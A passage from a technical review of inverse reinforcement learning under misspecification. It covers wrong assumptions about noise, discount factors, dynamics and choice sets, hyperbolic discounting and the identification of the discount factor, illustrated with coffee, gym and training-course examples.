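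Ghosal and colleagues also claim to prove that if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β̂. This does not hold in general, because another candidate reward may favour the chosen option by a wider margin than the true reward does, and it would then fit better under a Boltzmann model. The case for erring low therefore depends on the exponential result and the simulations.

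### Several sources with different noise

Assuming a single β for data of uneven quality can also make the learner wrong about which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose a household robot learns how much a person prefers filter coffee to instant by asking them to compare the two. The true difference in reward is 2, and the person answers with β = 1. The robot learns how much they prefer a clean kitchen to a dirty one from demonstrations they give with an awkward remote control. Here the true difference is 3, but β is only 0.5. If the robot assumes β̂ = 1 for both, it infers differences of 2 and 1.5. It would therefore dirty the kitchen to make filter coffee, although the person would rather have instant coffee and a clean kitchen.

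In another set of simulations, Ghosal and colleagues let the learner choose between asking for a demonstration, a comparison of two trajectories, or a decision about when to stop the robot. When the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, much of the harm from assuming 1 for everything came from the learner asking the wrong questions, because it underrated comparisons. Even when β was the same for all types of feedback, the learner gained more information from comparisons than from demonstrations if the person was noisy enough, because a noisy demonstrator has many uninformative options to choose by mistake, while a comparison offers only two options.

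They also ran a study in which seven people gave comparisons and demonstrations for five reward functions, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Estimating β separately for each type of feedback improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations and did not worsen what it inferred from the comparisons. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request. A gridworld study of seven people is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but its direction matches the simulations.

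Giving each demonstrator their own β does not always solve the problem. Kim and colleagues examine a maximum-entropy learner that sets each demonstrator's β from how suboptimal that demonstrator is. They construct datasets in which some mixture of the demonstrators comes arbitrarily close to the best possible behaviour, yet that behaviour is suboptimal by at least a fixed amount under the inferred reward. This doesn't contradict the theorems about β, because these demonstrators need not follow the learner's noise model. The method that Kim and colleagues propose has no noise model, but it needs true upper limits on each demonstrator's shortfall. Setting a limit too high leaves more candidate rewards, while setting it too low can exclude the true reward. As with β, it is therefore safer to underestimate people's skill at the task than to overestimate it.

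### Can a different noise level make up for a wrong discount factor?

An analyst who can't determine γ might try to compensate for the error by adjusting β. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on simulated people with a low discount factor. A learner that assumed the wrong γ̂ but fitted β̂ to the person's behaviour did better than one that used β̂ = 1, although often much worse than one that knew about the bias. When the true discount factor was 0.1, nearly all the candidate rewards they sampled fitted the behaviour about equally well, so the learner could not identify the true one.

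When the learner's discount factor γ̂ is wrong, fitting β̂ helps mainly by making the learner's inferences less confident. Suppose a person chooses between an early reward r and a reward L after n steps. Their log-odds of waiting are β(γⁿL − r), and the learner's model, given the true rewards, predicts β̂(γ̂ⁿL − r). Lowering β̂ brings the prediction closer to zero but cannot change its sign. If the person usually takes the early reward but γ̂ⁿL > r, the best fit is β̂ = 0, which treats the choices as random.

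### The transition probabilities

In the worst case, errors in the assumed dynamics are as dangerous as errors in γ. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate prove a theorem for the dynamics that closely matches the one for γ. It covers any behavioural model whose predictions stay the same under S'-redistribution, including all three standard models. If the learner's transition probabilities differ from the demonstrator's, even for a single action in a single state, the behavioural model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

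Their example is a square grid whose edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. An agent that tries to move right ends up one cell to the right, up-right or down-right, with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. The following two rewards fit their description.

| Actual movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
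| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, trying to move right earns an average of 1 under either reward: (1 + 1 + 1)/3 and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3. Trying to move left earns −1, and trying to move up or down earns 0, so demonstrators with these two rewards behave identically. On a dry floor, where every move succeeds, moving right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. A learner that assumes a dry floor infers that both demonstrators like moving right, so its inferred reward ranks dry-floor policies correctly for the first demonstrator but in exactly the reverse order for the second.

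Rewards like these, which favour diagonal moves to the right and penalise straight ones, resemble rewards that are common where a rare accident does great harm. Suppose that the coffee arrives with probability 0.9 and the pot otherwise boils over. One person gets a reward of 10 for coffee and 0 if the pot boils over, while another gets 33 and −207. The waiting step averages 9 for both, so they behave alike. If the probability of coffee is 0.89 instead, the pot is worth 8.0 to the first person and 5.9 to the second after discounting, so the second should now make instant coffee for a reward of 6. As with the discount factor, a smaller error in the dynamics does the same harm only if the rewards are more extreme.

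For a given demonstrator, the harm is again limited. Write E_τ for an average under the true dynamics and E_τ̂ for one under the assumed dynamics. A learner that keeps the demonstrator's value function V infers

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ ( E_τ[V(s')] − E_τ̂[V(s')] ).

The error for each action is at most the product of γ, the share of probability that the learner assigns to the wrong next states, and the spread of V. It therefore shrinks to zero as the assumed probabilities approach the true ones.

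We can use this formula to compare errors in transition probabilities with errors in the discount factor. In the two-door example, one door leads to a room worth 100 at γ = 0.99 and the other to a room worth nothing. If the learner wrongly believes that the first door leads to the empty room one time in a hundred, it infers a reward of 0.99 for walking through that door instead of 0. Assuming γ̂ = 0.98 gives almost the same error, a reward of 1. But the wrong γ̂ also doubles the inferred reward for every step inside the room, because an error in γ affects every action that leads to future rewards. An error in a transition probability affects only the action concerned, which here is walking through the door.

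The dynamics are also easier to check, because an analyst can often measure how the environment responds to actions. But the inference depends on what the demonstrator believed about the dynamics when choosing. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β to their behaviour gave no clear improvement over β̂ = 1, although it had helped with people who discounted too steeply.

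In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) study an MCE learner whose environment has different dynamics from the expert's. They prove a tight upper bound on the learner's loss in performance, in terms of the ℓ1 distance between the two sets of dynamics (the sum of the absolute differences between the transition probabilities). They also modify MCE IRL with ideas from robust reinforcement learning, which looks for policies that perform well under a range of possible dynamics. In experiments with finite and continuous decision problems, the modified algorithm's performance was more stable under mismatches than that of standard MCE IRL.

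The bound is compatible with the impossibility theorem because it limits how badly the learner performs, not how far the inferred reward is from the true one. It is therefore more useful for copying an expert's skill in a new environment than for finding out what the expert values.

### The available options

The learner also assumes a *choice set*, the options that the demonstrator chose from. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six types of feedback as choices from different sets. For example, a comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied errors in the assumed choice set in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020). According to Skalse and Abate, they showed that these errors can have catastrophic effects in some cases.

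A simple case is an option that exists only in the learner's model. Suppose the coffee pot is broken, so the person chooses between instant coffee, worth 6, and tea, worth 4. With β = 1, they choose instant coffee 88 percent of the time. A learner whose model still includes filter coffee observes 1,000 choices, none of them filter coffee. It infers that the person would choose filter coffee less than about 0.3 percent of the time, which puts its value below about 0.3, when the true value is 8.1. More data makes the error worse, because every further morning without filter coffee lowers the estimate. The comparison between tea and instant coffee remains correct, because under a Boltzmann model the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available.

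The opposite mistake is to overlook an option that does exist. This can be harmless in a one-off choice. If the analyst leaves out the mornings when the person went to a café, the ratio of tea to instant coffee stays the same. In a sequence of choices, however, the omission causes errors. If there are biscuits by the window where the person waits for the pot, they make waiting more attractive, and a learner whose model omits the biscuits attributes their appeal to the coffee.

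### How much irregularity each model tolerates

Demonstrators may also follow a different kind of rule from the one the learner assumes. Theorems 3.1 to 3.4 in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* establish exactly which rules each model tolerates when γ and the dynamics are correct. Skalse and Abate's stricter standard of success requires the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, and their weaker one requires only that it have the same optimal policies as the true reward.

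By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is very tolerant. By Theorem 3.1, a learner that assumes this model gets the optimal policies right if and only if the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and takes the best actions most often in every state. The learner gives the highest Q-value to the action taken most often, so the optimal policies agree if that action is always the best one. Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms would not need the positive-probability condition, because they would treat an action that never occurs as merely rare.

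Suppose a person puts the pot on 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks tea or instant coffee by tossing a coin. A Boltzmann-rational person would pick instant coffee more often than tea, because instant coffee is worth 6 to them and tea is worth 4. The learner still correctly infers that the pot is best, but it also infers that tea and instant coffee are equally good, so it can't tell which to recommend if the pot breaks. By Theorem 3.2, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates a wrong β but no other error under the stricter standard.

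The optimality model tolerates no misspecification by either standard (Theorem 3.3), because it treats every action the demonstrator takes as optimal, including mistakes. An analyst could avoid this by keeping only the most common action in each state before applying the model. The learner would then identify the optimal policies correctly whenever the demonstrator takes the best actions most often, as a Boltzmann-rational learner does, but it would learn nothing about how the other actions compare.

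The MCE model tolerates a wrong α by the stricter standard (Theorem 3.4), but an MCE learner can infer the wrong optimal policy from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who usually chooses the better option. Suppose the pot is worth 8.1 to a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, and instant coffee is worth 7.8. The person can wait for the pot at the table or at the window, and puts it on 57 percent of the time. An MCE learner with α = 1 adds 0.9 × log 2, or 0.62, to the pot's attractiveness because there are two places to wait. The person's log-odds in favour of the pot are only 0.3, so the learner infers that the pot is worth 0.32 less than instant coffee. A Boltzmann-rational learner can make the opposite mistake about an MCE demonstrator, by mistaking a taste for open options for a taste for filter coffee.

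Skalse and Abate conclude that the MCE model lies somewhere between the other two in robustness. That judgement depends on which demonstrators one considers plausible. By the weaker standard, each noisy model tolerates exactly the behaviour it would predict for some reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward. For the Boltzmann-rational model, this covers everyone who takes the best actions most often, a natural class that could include many real people. Skalse and Abate found no intuitive description of the corresponding class for the MCE model. The MCE model could still be the safer choice if real demonstrators value open options, or if the economists' account of unseen influences is right.

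### What would a model need to tolerate a wrong discount factor?

The tolerance in Theorem 3.1 does not extend to γ, because the best action depends on γ. For the coffee drinker, the best choice is instant coffee at γ = 0.5 but the pot at γ = 0.9. Someone can therefore behave sensibly by their own discount factor and still fall outside the class that a learner with a different γ̂ tolerates.

Skalse and Abate note that to escape the impossibility results for γ, a model would have to make behaviour depend on some feature of the reward that doesn't affect the ranking of policies. The timing of the reward might be such a feature. Suppose that people are drawn to immediate reward as such, and add a tenth of each action's immediate reward to its value when they choose. In the three-state environment, the demonstrators with the rewards (0, 10, 8) and (180, −190, 8) would then no longer behave identically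 at γ = 0.9. Their log-odds of taking the detour would be 0.2 and 18.2, so the learner could easily tell them apart.

However, a model is not robust just because it falls outside the theorem. Behaviour still leaves one number per state undetermined, so a model that removes the ambiguity due to shaping must leave some other ambiguity. Any ambiguity other than shaping or the scale of the reward affects the ranking of policies even when γ̂ is correct. The model would also have to describe people accurately. Models without exponential discounting may also fall outside the theorem, because the terms in potential shaping no longer cancel in the same way.

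Feedback that involves no delay is a more promising source of information about timing. In one of the feedback types in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, a person assigns a number directly to a kind of state and action. If they rate only the immediate reward, their answer doesn't depend on γ, and it can rule out shaped rewards that can't be ruled out from behaviour. The analyst must then trust that people can separate how much they like a step from how much they like where it leads.

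The table shows what each model preserves when only one assumption is wrong, data is unlimited, and the environment and discount factor stay the same after the reward is learned.

| Wrong assumption | Optimality model | Boltzmann-rational model | MCE model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level | No guarantee if there is any noise | Ranking of all policies, if one β applies to all the data | Ranking of all policies, if one α applies to all the data |
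| Kind of noise | No guarantee | Optimal policies, if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often | Optimal policies, if the model predicts the same behaviour for some reward with the same optimal policies |
| Discount factor | No guarantee; a small error can change the inferred reward abruptly | No guarantee across all rewards; for a given demonstrator, the error shrinks with the error in γ̂ if the selection rule is smooth | As for the Boltzmann-rational model |
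| Transition probabilities | No guarantee; a small error can change the inferred reward abruptly | No guarantee across all rewards; for a given demonstrator, the error shrinks with the error in the dynamics if the selection rule is smooth | As for the Boltzmann-rational model |
| An option that doesn't exist | In a one-off choice, the chosen option still beats the real alternatives | In a one-off choice, the ranking of the real options | In a one-off choice, the ranking of the real options |

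## What if the demonstrator does not discount exponentially?

So far, the demonstrator has always had some true discount factor γ that the learner could in principle have assumed. If the demonstrator does not discount exponentially, no value of γ̂ is right. The best-known alternative is *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives a reward t steps away the weight

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where a larger k means less patience. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite a large body of behavioural research that finds that this curve describes people and other animals better than an exponential one.

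With hyperbolic discounting, the factor for each further step of delay rises with t, whereas γ is constant. For the step from t to t + 1, the factor is (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + 1)). With k = 1, it is 0.5 for the first step and 11/12, or about 0.92, for the eleventh. A hyperbolic discounter is therefore impatient about short delays but fairly patient about extending long ones.

A learner that assumes exponential discounting can match the hyperbolic weight at one delay but not at others. In the table, k = 1, the true late reward is 100, and the learner assumes γ̂ = 0.787, which matches the hyperbolic weight at a delay of 10 steps. As in the earlier delay example, the learner is given the early reward and the noise level.

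| Delay in steps | Hyperbolic weight | γ that gives the same weight | Inferred late reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 64 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.787 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.859 | 576 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 0.892 | 4,294 |

If all the choices in the data involve the same delay, wrongly assuming exponential discounting causes no error, because a suitable γ̂ can match the demonstrator's discounting at that delay. Errors arise when delays vary or when people choose in advance.

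### A preference that reverses

Suppose the coffee drinker discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Instant coffee is worth 6 immediately, and filter coffee is worth 9 on average one step later. In the kitchen, the person discounts filter coffee to 9/2 = 4.5, so with β = 1 they make instant 82 percent of the time.

Now suppose the person can programme a machine ten steps ahead and can't change the order afterwards. Instant coffee will arrive after 10 steps and filter coffee after 11. Instant is worth 6/11 = 0.55 and filter 9/12 = 0.75, so the person orders filter coffee 55 percent of the time. The preference has reversed, even though the rewards and the one-step delay between the two coffees are the same as before.

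A learner that assumes exponential discounting can't explain this reversal with any rewards for the two coffees. If it infers rewards of I for instant and F for filter, the value of filter minus that of instant is γ̂F − I in the kitchen and γ̂¹⁰(γ̂F − I) ten steps ahead, and these always have the same sign. If it assumes γ̂ = 0.9 and knows that I = 6, it infers F = 5.0 from the choices in the kitchen and F = 7.3 from the advance orders, both below the true value of 9.

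To fit both sets of choices, the learner has to infer a false reward for an action. It could keep F = 7.3 and infer that the person dislikes putting the pot on, with a reward of −2.1, or keep F = 5.0 and infer that the person enjoys ordering filter coffee in advance, with a reward of 0.73. Such errors affect predictions. If filter coffee became as quick to make as instant, the person would prefer filter by 9 to 6. A learner that had inferred a dislike of the pot would value filter at 7.3 − 2.1 = 5.2 and predict that the person would still prefer instant.

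### Three ways to act when preferences change

A hyperbolic discounter measures every delay from the present, so the relative weights of two future rewards change as their dates approach. Only exponential discounting avoids this. The trade-off between rewards at delays t and t + 1 stays the same as both approach only if D(t + 1)/D(t) is the same for every t, where D(t) is the weight on a reward t steps away. Since D(0) = 1, this means D(t) = γᵗ.

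Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a person deciding whether to join a gym. The person can go home (reward 0) or buy a membership (−1). After buying it, they can go home (0) or exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30). With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it is better than going home. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

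The demonstrator's behavior depends on how they plan. A *naive* agent picks the plan that looks best now and wrongly expects to stick to it. A *sophisticated* agent correctly predicts its later choices and picks the best current action given those choices. A *committed* agent, which Skalse and Abate call resolute, follows the plan that was best at the start, even after its preferences have changed. With exponential discounting, all three behave the same way.

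Suppose a learner assumes exponential discounting and uses the optimality model. The last column of the table gives the values of γ̂ at which the true rewards would explain each person's behavior.

| Way of acting | Behaviour | γ̂ that fits the true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | Buys the membership and exercises | 0.59 or more |
| Sophisticated | Goes home at once | 0.59 or less |
| Naive | Buys the membership, then goes home | None |

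All three people have the same rewards and the same k, yet the committed one looks patient and the sophisticated one looks impatient. The naive one looks like neither, because no exponential discounter would pay for a membership and then leave. The learner therefore has to infer that buying a membership costs that person nothing or is even pleasant in itself.

### What the behaviour leaves undetermined

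To study what a learner could infer if it knew the right discount function, Skalse and Abate define a noisy, Boltzmann-rational version of each of the three ways of acting. The versions differ in how they value actions. The naive version values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation, judged by present preferences. The sophisticated version replaces the best continuation with the one the agent would choose if it made no errors. With β = 1, a naive person buys the membership 73 percent of the time and a sophisticated one 27 percent. Once at the gym, both exercise 27 percent of the time.

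The committed version discounts every reward from the start, so what it does in a state can depend on when it gets there. Skalse and Abate give an example with k = 1, in which an agent chooses between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later. If it faces this choice at the start, the discounted rewards are 2 and 1.5, so it takes the earlier one. If it faces the choice after two steps, they are 2/3 and 3/4, so it waits for the later one.

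Skalse and Abate prove that the naive and sophisticated models, like the Boltzmann-rational one, leave one number per state undetermined. They call the reward changes that don't affect behaviour under these two models naive and sophisticated potential shaping. Unlike ordinary potential shaping, these changes have no simple formula and must be calculated backwards from the end of the task. They do not characterise the ambiguity for the committed model. A committed agent's behaviour can vary with time but its reward cannot, so some of the changes that would leave a naive agent's behaviour the same may be impossible.

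All these results assume that the task ends within a fixed number of steps. Without an end, a constant reward of 1 per step would have an infinite value, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

The remaining ambiguity does no harm if the learner only wants to predict the same person in the same environment. It matters if a planner with another discount function uses the reward. In the gym example, add 20 to the reward for buying the membership and subtract 40 from the reward for each action at the gym:

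| Action | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the membership | −1 | 19 |
| Exercise | −16 | −56 |
| Go home from the gym | 0 | −40 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |

With k = 1, a loss of 40 one step away exactly offsets a gain of 20 now. The two rewards therefore produce the same behaviour, whether the person is naive, sophisticated or committed. But for a planner with γₑ = 0.9, buying the membership and exercising is worth 8.9 under the true reward and −7.1 under the alternative. The planner would recommend the gym under the true reward and advise against it under the alternative, even though the learner's behavioural model was perfect.

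Skalse and Abate generalise this in two theorems. If two discount functions differ at some delay the task could involve, there is an environment in which a learner that observes behaviour under one cannot work out behaviour under the other, whatever the true reward (Theorem 8). If the functions differ at the first step, the same is true in every environment with a fixed end in which actions affect which state comes next (Theorem 9). In both cases, the ambiguity can also change which policy is optimal for an exponential discounter.

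The proof of Theorem 9 doesn't fully cover committed agents. It relies on an offset like the one above and handles the other models by analogy. But if a committed agent with k = 1 makes the choice one step after the start, it discounts the gain of 20 to 10 and the later loss of 40 to 13.3. The two no longer cancel, so the change in the reward would affect its behaviour.

The ambiguity can matter even if the discount function stays the same. Suppose the learner knows that the gym customer is naive with k = 1 and has to predict what the customer would do if they could commit to a plan. One reward that fits the customer's behaviour exactly is 1 for buying a membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for everything else. Under this reward, a customer who could commit would buy the membership and go home, whereas under the true reward they would exercise. The learner needs a further assumption, such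 as that nobody enjoys paying for a membership, to distinguish someone who gives in to temptation from someone who never wanted to exercise.

Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL alone can't identify the correct optimal policy for such people, though they acknowledge that it isn't obvious which policy is correct for someone whose preferences change. One candidate is the policy with the highest undiscounted total. They prove in an appendix that a hyperbolic discounter who compares two policies from far enough ahead prefers the one with the higher undiscounted total. In the gym example, exercising earns 13 without discounting. A helper might take this distant preference as what the person wants on reflection, but the person's behaviour can't show that this is the right choice.

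### Is a hyperbolic model as fragile as an exponential one?

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, Skalse and Abate asked whether a result like their impossibility theorem for γ also holds for hyperbolic discounting. The later paper does not settle this and lists misspecified discount functions as a topic for future work. But its method of constructing equivalent rewards is enough to answer one version of the question.

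Suppose a reward gives x for entering a suitable state, −(1 + k)x for leaving it, and zero otherwise. A naive or sophisticated agent with parameter k acts as if this reward were zero, because a loss of (1 + k)x on the next step offsets a gain of x now. The same holds if x is negative. An exponential planner with γₑ ≠ 1/(1 + k), however, ranks all policies in opposite orders for positive and negative x. If k̂ differs from k, γₑ cannot equal both 1/(1 + k) and 1/(1 + k̂), so the argument for exponential models also applies here. The learner therefore cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, however close k̂ is to k.

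This version uses exponential discounting to evaluate the inferred reward. Evaluating it with the demonstrator's own hyperbolic discounting would require a ranking of policies, but a hyperbolic discounter ranks policies differently at different times. It is an open question whether a wrong k̂ would be as damaging under that evaluation.

For a given demonstrator and a single late reward, hyperbolic models tolerate errors much better. If the learner has the right curve but the wrong parameter, it infers

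L̂ = L (1 + k̂n)/(1 + kn)

for a reward L after n steps. However long the delay, the inferred reward is never off by more than the ratio of k̂ to k. Doubling k from 0.01 to 0.02 inflates a reward 500 steps away by 83 percent. Under exponential discounting, lowering γ̂ from 0.99 to 0.98 inflates it about 160 times.

That advantage disappears if the learner assumes the wrong type of curve. If the person discounts exponentially with γ = 0.99 and the learner assumes a hyperbolic curve with k̂ = 0.01, the two curves nearly agree for delays of up to 10 steps. At a delay of 500 steps, however, the learner infers only 4 percent of the true reward.

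A hyperbolic learner also has to assume how the demonstrator acts, and that assumption can be wrong too. If it assumes that the gym customer is sophisticated when they are naive, it makes the same mistake as an exponential learner and infers that they don't mind paying for a membership they won't use. If it assumes that a sophisticated customer is naive, it infers from their refusal to buy that the gym isn't worth it. With the other rewards known, it would infer that the benefits are worth less than 27, when they are worth 30. Skalse and Abate leave open which of the three models fits people best.

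Simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that an approximate model of the right bias can still be better than no model of it. The case for a hyperbolic model is strongest when the data contain preference reversals, because a learner that assumes exponential discounting can explain those only with noise or invented rewards. The extra assumptions help little when every choice involves a similar delay.

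### Donuts and a vegetarian cafe

A learner can consider several possibilities instead of fixing these extra assumptions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a Bayesian learner that jointly infers a person's preferences, k, noise level and beliefs about the environment. It also infers whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated. The learner starts with uniform priors over limited ranges.

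The demonstrators walk around a small map with two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a place can be tempting at close range without being the best choice overall. One walker sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, but comes to a donut shop on the way and goes in. Another takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop and reaches the cafe.

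A walker who only wanted a donut could have gone to the nearer branch. If the learner is given that the first walker has accurate beliefs and likes both branches equally, it infers that the walker is either very noisy or naive. A naive walker must value the cafe more than a donut, or they would not have set off towards it. But they can't value it much more, or they would have walked past the donut shop.

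In another scenario, the same person goes to the donut shop twice and takes the long route to the cafe once. A time-consistent model infers that they prefer donuts and treats the trip to the cafe as noise, which also makes its predictions of later choices vague. Evans and colleagues' learner gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, because it can interpret the detour as an attempt to avoid temptation. This probability rises if the prior makes high noise less likely.

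Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the walker had accurate beliefs and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. The participants gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
- Another 71 people saw one of the two walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. The learner and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each walk. False beliefs and ordinary preferences did better than time inconsistency. For example, the walker who took the long route might have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.
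- Fifty people saw the three trips, and 54 percent inferred a preference for the cafe.

The last result only weakly supports the learner's 0.59. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points, wide enough to include an even split. If each participant gave one yes-or-no answer, the usual 95 percent margin would be about 14 points. The experiments also measure agreement with human intuition rather than accuracy, because the walkers were invented and had no true preferences to recover. Evans and colleagues call for other standards of comparison.

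The second experiment shows a drawback of flexible models, which is that they can explain the same behavior in several ways. A single walk can fit a false belief, a liking for one branch or a failure of self-control, and each implies different preferences. The discount parameter k also trades off against the rewards. The long route is best explained when k and the cafe's appeal are in balance, so a higher k can go with a higher value for the cafe. Fixing k at a wrong value would hide this uncertainty and bias the inferred reward. Inferring k preserves the uncertainty but makes the result depend heavily on the prior.

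*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of human error share another assumption, that the person's policy is fixed over time. But people may learn about their own weaknesses. Someone who has paid for three gym memberships and never used them may become sophisticated and stop buying them. A learner that assumes a fixed policy could wrongly infer that they have lost interest in getting fit.

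## Can the discount factor be learned from behaviour instead of assumed?

Behaviour alone can't determine γ. An analyst who doesn't trust any assumed value of γ̂ could estimate it along with the reward, much as Evans and colleagues did with k, but the methods that work all add an assumption about the reward or another source of data.

The discount factor is hard to learn from an MCE policy because, for every assumed value γ̂ below 1, some reward fits the policy perfectly. The best achievable fit is therefore the same at each of these values, so comparing fits can't identify the correct one.

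In the training-course example, the learner observes only how often the untrained person takes the course and how often the trained person works. It must use both frequencies to infer the two unknown rewards, 2.2 for a year's work and −1.61 × γ̂/(1 − γ̂) for the course, so every γ̂ fits the data equally well. A penalty on large rewards would make the learner choose γ̂ = 0, where the inferred reward for the course is zero, however patient the person is.

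Economists have known for decades that choices alone do not determine the reward, the beliefs and the discount factor γ. Rawat and Rust credit Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), among others, with showing this. Recent work often does not estimate γ. Van der Laan and colleagues, for example, treat it as known because identifying it "requires additional assumptions or sources of information".

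Almost any extra assumption about the reward will produce an estimate of γ, even if the assumption is false. Suppose an analyst assumes that people dislike the course as much as they like a year's work. Then 1.61 × γ̂/(1 − γ̂) must equal 2.2, which gives γ̂ = 0.58. Assuming that they dislike the course twice as much gives 0.73. The true ratio in the example is 6.6, which gives the correct value of 0.9. All three assumptions fit the behaviour perfectly. When economists estimate γ after restricting the reward to a formula with a few parameters, the estimate may likewise depend on the formula.

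Experiments on patience avoid the problem by fixing the rewards. If a person is indifferent between 90 dollars now and 100 dollars in a year, and the experimenter assumes that value is proportional to money, the annual discount factor is 0.9. In IRL the rewards are unknown, so the learner needs another way to separate them from γ.

### Equal rewards now, different futures

One way to learn the discount factor γ from behaviour is to compare two situations in which an action has the same immediate reward but different future consequences. Economists call the assumption that the immediate rewards are equal an *exclusion restriction*, because it excludes the difference between the situations from the immediate reward. Any difference in behaviour must then come from the future consequences, and its size depends on γ.

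Suppose the coffee drinker sometimes has only a slow pot, which takes two steps instead of one. It is no more trouble to put on and just as likely to boil over. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the log-odds of choosing the pot over instant coffee are 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1 for the ordinary pot and 0.81 × 9 − 6 = 1.29 for the slow one. The learner doesn't need to know how much the person likes instant coffee or dislikes handling the pot, because both cancel when it subtracts one from the other:

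2.1 − 1.29 = 9γ̂ − 9γ̂², so γ̂(1 − γ̂) = 0.09.

This assumes that the learner knows the average reward of 9 for the finished coffee, but even then the equation has two solutions for the discount factor, 0.9 and 0.1. A patient person hardly minds an extra step, and neither does a very impatient one, because coffee one step away is already worth very little to them. If the learner chose 0.1, it would infer that putting the pot on has an immediate reward 1.2 higher than having instant coffee, and this would still fit both sets of choices.

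A third pot that takes three steps would be enough to identify γ. The log-odds fall by 0.81 from the first pot to the second and by 0.729 from the second to the third. The ratio of these falls is γ, 0.9, whatever the coffee is worth. A fourth pot would test whether the person discounts exponentially. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, the first and second falls give an estimate of 0.5, while the second and third give 0.6.

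The same reasoning works when the situations lead to further choices. Take an MCE demonstrator and a reference action a₀ whose reward is zero in every state. Suppose action a has the same reward in states s₁ and s₂. The formula for rewards under a reference action then gives

α log [π(a | s₁)/π(a₀ | s₁)] − α log [π(a | s₂)/π(a₀ | s₂)] = γ [D(s₁) − D(s₂)],

where D(s) is the expected value of the next state after a minus the expected value of the next state after a₀. The learner observes the left-hand side. It can calculate D for any γ from how often the demonstrator takes the reference action, so γ is the only unknown.

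To apply this to the training course, suppose a second town offers the same course with a harder exam, which only half the students pass. Those who fail stay untrained and can try again. If people dislike the course equally in both towns, each value of γ predicts a different rate of enrolment in the second town:

| γ | Share taking the course in the first town | Predicted share in the second town |
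|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.02% |

Enrolment falls more steeply for patient people. They place a high value on the years of work that follow the course, so they must also dislike the course a great deal, or more than half of them would take it in the first town. Halving the chance of passing removes much of their reason to put up with it.

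Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, study exclusion restrictions in general. They find that each restriction gives an equation in which γ is the only unknown, and that finitely many values of γ solve it, but not necessarily just one. In a problem with finitely many states, the right-hand side of the equation is a ratio of polynomials in γ that is zero at γ = 0. If the observed log-odds differ, the equation fails at γ = 0 and so can have only finitely many solutions. Rawat and Rust summarise the result as identifying the discount factor under certain restrictions on rewards, which leaves out the possibility of several solutions.

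Some behaviour doesn't fit any discount factor, which can reveal that a restriction is false. In the example with two pots, the log-odds can fall by at most 2.25, the maximum of 9γ(1 − γ). A fall of 3 would mean that the slow pot differed from the ordinary one in some other way, or that part of the model was wrong. A smaller violation would go unnoticed. For example, if the harder exam also makes the course more stressful, fewer people will take it in the second town, and the learner will overestimate their patience.

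### Impatience or pessimism?

These methods also depend on correct assumptions about people's beliefs. Rawat and Rust note that Abbring and Daljord's result assumes rational expectations, meaning that people know the true transition probabilities. Suppose the coffee drinker thinks the pot boils over one time in five, when the true rate is one in ten. They value the pot at 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 instead of 8.1. A learner that is given every reward but assumes the drinker's beliefs are correct solves γ̂ × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2 and gets γ̂ = 0.8 instead of 0.9, attributing the effect of pessimism to impatience.

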